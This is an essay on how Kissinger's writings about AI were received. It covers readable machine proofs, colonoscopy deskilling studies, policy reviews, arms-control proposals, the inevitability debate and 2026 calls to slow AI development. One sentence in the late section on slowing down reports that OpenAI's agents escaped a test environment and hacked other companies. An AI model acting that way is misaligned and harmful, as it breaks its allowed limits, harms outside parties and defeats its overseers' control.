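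People may also come to understand OpenAI's 166 pages. Gamburd reports that the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers considers the machines' proofs badly written rather than unreadable, and expects that to be a temporary annoyance. Gamburd allows that Gowers may be right. The first mathematicians to write a paper about the construction needed Claude and ChatGPT to decipher its statements, and they did not claim to have verified it. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI on closely related equations a few weeks earlier, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

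Even before that, people had come to understand a machine's proof. In the spring of 2026, as Gamburd recounts, Liam Price worked with an AI model to solve Erdős Problem 1196, one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman worked out what the solution meant and rewrote it so that people could read it. Eight authors, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, then expanded it into a paper. They also used its key idea to give a cleaner proof of the Erdős Primitive Set Conjecture, which they could hardly have done without understanding the idea.

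Explaining the machine proof was a job in itself. Gamburd also cites Grant Sanderson, who makes popular math videos and thinks the expanded paper arguably deserves more celebration than it got. Sanderson wants mathematicians to give academic credit for good new explanations, which would encourage people to explain other machine proofs.

These cases suggest a possibility that Kissinger overlooked. A machine that cannot explain itself may still produce an argument that people can understand. Readers can follow a proof without knowing how a model found it, just as they can with a human mathematician's proof. This helps only when the result comes with an argument. The network that picked out the antibiotic halicin only scored compounds, so the researchers had to look for the reasons themselves.

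### The fear of lost skill

Even if people can understand AI's results, they may lose the habit of working things out themselves. Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018) took this to be the essay's main warning. Daniel Weld, who studied how people interact with computers, told Axios he worried that human abilities "may atrophy". Darrin McMahon, a historian of the Enlightenment, expected people to become "dumber in some ways" even as they processed far more information. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber said the answer was simply not to rely on such systems blindly. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, regarded AI at that stage as a tool like a calculator.

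Axios assumed that Kissinger was talking about a future AI with human-like abilities in many fields, but people can also lose skills by using much simpler AI. The most direct test of this so far has involved doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

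In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology of how doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI assistance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures. The researchers compared 1,443 unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors from the three months before the centers introduced AI and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop could be small or large. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the difference.

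A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients it was about the same as at the start.

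Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may therefore be temporary. Their trial could have missed a modest lasting effect among the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

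Spotting a growth on a screen also depends more on attention than on reasoning, so neither study directly tests Kissinger's fear that people will lose the ability to explain things for themselves. Go players improved after AI arrived, but the Polish doctors may have got worse. One plausible reason is that professional players study with a program and compete without it, while the doctors had a machine marking areas on the screen as they worked.

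## Praise from the policy world and the charge that he treated AI as inevitable

Kissinger's most appreciative readers worked in foreign policy and defense. They valued him less for his account of neural networks than for asking what AI would do to people, when their own field mostly asked which country would lead in it. Other reviewers thought that he and his co-authors added little beyond the question. The harshest accused them of presenting AI's advance as unstoppable.

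### What policy readers valued

Even Marc Rotenberg, who used Kant to criticize *The Age of AI*, admired the 2018 essay. He called it "remarkable" in Issues in Science and Technology, because most foreign-policy experts interested in AI were then "laser-focused on the rise of China". Kissinger had dealt with China for half a century, but he spent only one sentence noting that other countries had made AI a national project. He urged the United States to study, above all, how AI relates to "humanistic traditions".

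In *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye praised the "lucidity and wisdom" of the 2021 book. When he tried GPT-3, it produced a plausible false news story about him in less than a minute, and he wondered what such programs could do to an election in its final days. Nye singled out the authors' proposals for testing AI systems before anyone relies on them and for training professional auditors to check them, but he wished they had explained more fully how people could control AI, at home or abroad.

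Military reviewers also mostly praised the book. An Air Force major writing in Strategic Studies Quarterly called it "a fascinating exploration". Glenn (2023), in *Book Review* for the Army War College, recommended it as an "effective primer" but said readers who already knew the subject would find little new.

Some reviewers were less forgiving. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, was so unmoved by the book that he had GPT-3 write part of his review, *A Robot Wrote This Book Review* (2021). The generated text included a prediction that the book would become a "go-to guide", but Roose found it "cursory and shallow in places". He complained that it proposed restricting the use of AI to develop biological weapons without explaining how to do so or who might object. Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* (2021) called the book a "stolid and unimaginative primer" that kept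 returning to AlphaZero and halicin. John Sutherlin, a political scientist, saw no need to revisit the Middle Ages to discuss computers that make decisions. In Joint Force Quarterly, he responded to the book's call for governments, universities and companies to set limits on AI by writing, "I guess the question is 'How?'" He thought most of his frustrations would vanish if he read the book as a policy briefing.

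Nye, Roose and Sutherlin all complained that the authors named goals without saying how to reach them. They disagreed about how much credit the authors deserved for raising the subject at all. That depends on who was listening, a point Peter McCluskey made about Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. McCluskey, who writes for readers worried about AI risk, found the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" and thought some of its descriptions of current AI were years out of date. But *Genesis* cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the danger of superhuman AI, without criticizing them. McCluskey expected this, coming from Kissinger, to lead some political and military leaders to take the danger more seriously.

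### The commission Congress created

In May 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis urged President Trump to adopt a national AI strategy, according to MeriTalk's *Mattis Urged AI Strategy Earlier This Year, Report Says*. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2018), drawing on a New York Times report, adds that Mattis quoted Kissinger's article and recommended a presidential commission. The essay was online by May 18, when Boing Boing (2018) quoted it, so it reached the cabinet quickly.

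Mattis used it for his own purpose. He wanted the country to lead in defense and in the broader "transformation of the human condition". Kissinger had used that phrase to complain that governments would rather investigate AI's uses for security than study its effects on people.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, but the dates don't suggest that it was answering Kissinger's call. ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) dates the House bill to March 20, about two months before the essay appeared, and LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) dates a Senate version to May 9. Kissinger may have helped advance the idea afterwards, but Mattis's memo is evidence only that the essay reached the White House, not that it changed a vote in Congress.

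The commission also had a different job from the one Kissinger had described. He wanted "eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision, but Congress asked NSCAI to consider how to advance AI for the country's security and defense needs, as The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* recounts. Records that the privacy group EPIC (2020) published show that the commission's tasks included ethics only in connection with national security and defense. This mandate was very close to the narrow inquiry Kissinger had complained about.

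Schmidt chaired NSCAI, and Kissinger spoke at its conference in November 2019. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* reported that he criticized developers for not thinking through the implications of their work. After NSCAI had finished, Rotenberg wrote that the study Kissinger had proposed in 2018 was "still to be done".

### Arms control for software

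Kissinger's most detailed policy proposal concerned war. In November 2022 he warned that without limits on AI the leading powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe", as the columnist David Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out a plan in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, six weeks before Kissinger's death.

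Kissinger and Allison began with how the United States and the Soviet Union had managed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The rivals banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defenses and worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They acknowledged that AI would be harder to control because private companies lead its development, inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles, and the technology moves too fast for negotiations that take decades.

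They therefore wanted to start at home. Each company building large models would form a group to study the models' human and geopolitical effects, and a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, such as stress tests for extreme risks before a model's release. The commission would be modeled on NSCAI and made up of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies, instead of the eminent thinkers Kissinger had proposed earlier. Presidents Biden and Xi would meet privately to compare their views of the dangers and what they were doing about them. Scientists from both countries would advise them, and formal negotiations might eventually lead to an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

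Nye had identified verification as the main difficulty two years earlier. He wrote that swarms of AI-guided drones are harder to verify than missiles, and that the algorithms that guide them are "even more elusive". The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised the political objection that Beijing was unlikely to agree to help Washington stop the spread of dangerous AI while Washington was using export controls to deny China the technology.

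Biden and Xi met in California that November and agreed to hold government talks on AI. A year later they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These were steps in the direction Kissinger and Allison wanted, but the two governments had their own reasons to take them, and the article described the November gathering as an opportunity that was already scheduled.

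### From an open question to an "unstoppable" revolution

Rotenberg wrote that *The Age of AI* had a "deep current" of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a fixed course to which society can only adapt. He wrote that Kissinger had warned in 2018 that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes than people, but that the book treated AI's advance as inevitable and its opponents as lacking courage. According to the book, once AI does a task better than people, failing to use it may seem "perverse or even negligent".

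Rotenberg's quotation leaves out a qualification. The Nation's fuller version shows that the authors were writing about a failure to use AI "at least as an adjunct to human efforts". This more modest claim is plausible in medicine. Nye asked whether doctors might face malpractice suits for overriding a more reliable machine's reading of a mammogram. The claim is weaker where accuracy is not all that matters. For example, a person refused a loan may be entitled to a reason even if the machine predicts defaults better than a banker would.

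Rotenberg also overstated the contrast when he wrote that Kissinger's fear of error was "nowhere to be found" in the book. Nye's review describes a passage about how AI can miss blunders that any child would catch, which is why the authors wanted so much testing. The Nation thought it was "not entirely accurate" that Kissinger's skepticism had disappeared, since he still sounded pessimistic at times, but agreed with Rotenberg that the book assumed AI was inevitable.

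The assumption that AI was inevitable predated the book. In their 2019 Atlantic article, the trio had already declared that "This revolution is unstoppable" and that trying to halt it would "cede the future" to people with more courage. Mind Matters mocked the article for telling people how to change "so that we may be made worthy of the promises of AI". The change in tone therefore came when Schmidt and Huttenlocher joined Kissinger in print, two years before *The Age of AI*. It had begun to appear in Kissinger's own essay, where he asked many questions about how to live with AI but never whether to build less of it.

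Other reviewers read the book the opposite way. Roose commended the authors for avoiding "A.I. fatalism", the belief that nobody can change AI's course, and quoted their statement that "humans still control" it. The Army War College and Air Force reviewers also came away with the message that people remain in charge. The book supports both readings, because the authors thought AI was certain to arrive but its values were still undecided.

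One important exception is a passage, quoted by Rotenberg, predicting that AI will go on relying on machine learning, so people will not know what it learns or how. This treats opacity as a fixed property of the technology. But grandmasters have learned new ideas from AlphaZero and interpretability research has had partial success, and both are evidence against that view. Rotenberg wanted governments to demand transparency, and pointed out that many had already chosen to make AI fit human values instead of the other way round. Between 2019 and 2021 the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO all adopted principles or recommendations for AI.

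### Who benefits if AI is inevitable

Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman thought the claim that AI is inevitable had a purpose. In The American Prospect (2021) they described *The Age of AI* as a companion to Schmidt's work at NSCAI, whose final report recommended $40 billion in federal investment in AI and warned that China might overtake the United States. They argued that if AI is coming regardless, the public has no reason to debate whether it wants AI. The large technology companies then look like national infrastructure, too important to regulate or break up, and public money flows to them and to the universities that work with them.

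Whittaker and Suchman noticed that most of the book's success stories came from Google or companies it had bought, while the examples from Microsoft and Facebook were Tay and flawed content moderation. They also pointed to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organization Schmidt launched in October 2021, just before the book came out. Schmidt modeled it on a privately funded project that Kissinger led in the 1950s and, by their account, used to argue for a huge increase in military spending. The Nation added that Schmidt still owned about 1% of Google's stock.

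In the same review, Whittaker and Suchman called AI "brittle, systemically biased" and far less impressive than the authors made it sound. The progress of the past five years weakens that charge of brittleness, but not their argument about who benefits. Companies gain by persuading people that resistance is useless even if AI is unreliable, and they gain more if it is as powerful as the models of 2026. The reviewers' best evidence that AI's spread is a choice was that campaigns against facial recognition and workplace surveillance had already won what they called "significant battles".

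The claim that nobody could halt AI could be true even if it served someone's interests. Kissinger and his co-authors had a serious reason for believing it, since a country that abstains from AI leaves the technology to its rivals. Sutherlin, who disliked the book, agreed that "the AI ship has sailed" and asked whether any nation would burn its calculators in favor of the abacus. Kissinger and Allison wrote that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. For that reason, they rejected Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI.

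Kissinger himself took part in a partial exception in 1969, when Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, after a policy review that Kissinger oversaw as national security adviser. The decision was easier because the United States already had such weapons and could rely on its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its program. The episode shows that a great power can decide to stop, but also that others might be afraid to because a rival could secretly continue.

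### Kissinger's fear and other fears about AI

Whether people should want to slow AI down depends on what they fear from it. Kissinger mainly feared that people would lose their understanding of the world. Many AI safety researchers are more concerned that a highly capable system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that nobody will be able to stop it. That concern was behind a 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public supports it. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

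Kissinger's fear is related to this one, because people who cannot follow a system's reasoning will find it harder to notice that it has the wrong aim. He and his co-authors later wrote in *Genesis* that "we might become extinct". McCluskey couldn't tell whether they thought extinction would be worse than the end of democracy.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions may gradually stop responding to what people want, even if no machine seizes power. Of these views, this is the closest to Kissinger's, because in both, people give up their position one convenient step at a time. But better explanations would do much more for Kissinger's problem than for Kulveit's, since workers might understand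 why nobody needs them and still have no influence.

Rotenberg, Whittaker and Suchman were more concerned with harm that AI was already doing, such as repeating past discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal sentencing. Rotenberg was annoyed by the book's response that "bias besets all aspects of society". Such bias is harder to correct when a system is opaque, but investigators can often detect it without understanding the system, by comparing how it treats different groups. A government that attended only to Kissinger's question about human reason could easily overlook the people harmed by this discrimination.

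### Slowing down together

In 2026 the people building AI began to discuss slowing it down. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still sounded much like the 2019 article when he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June his company thought a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

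A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

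Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two labs prefers, in order, racing while the other slows down, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. Each lab then does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. If a lab believes that winning the race could be catastrophic, racing alone is no longer its favorite outcome, and good evidence that the others will slow down may be enough for it to slow down too.

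The employees' statement supports the 2019 article's point that halting alone may well cede the future to a rival, but it undermines the claim that the revolution is "unstoppable", because rivals can agree to halt together. Kissinger understood this about nuclear weapons, and he spent his last months proposing such agreements for AI.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei proposed federal legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next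 one. He still opposed a general pause.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can usually afford audits more easily than small ones. However, the waiting period would hold back whichever lab was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Whittaker and Suchman made a similar objection in 2021, but they suspected the industry of profiting from the belief that nobody can slow AI, rather than from a plan to slow it.

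Congress had enacted none of Amodei's proposals by early December. Even if it did, an American law would not bind Chinese companies, and the United States would still need the kind of agreement with Beijing that Kissinger and Allison had proposed.
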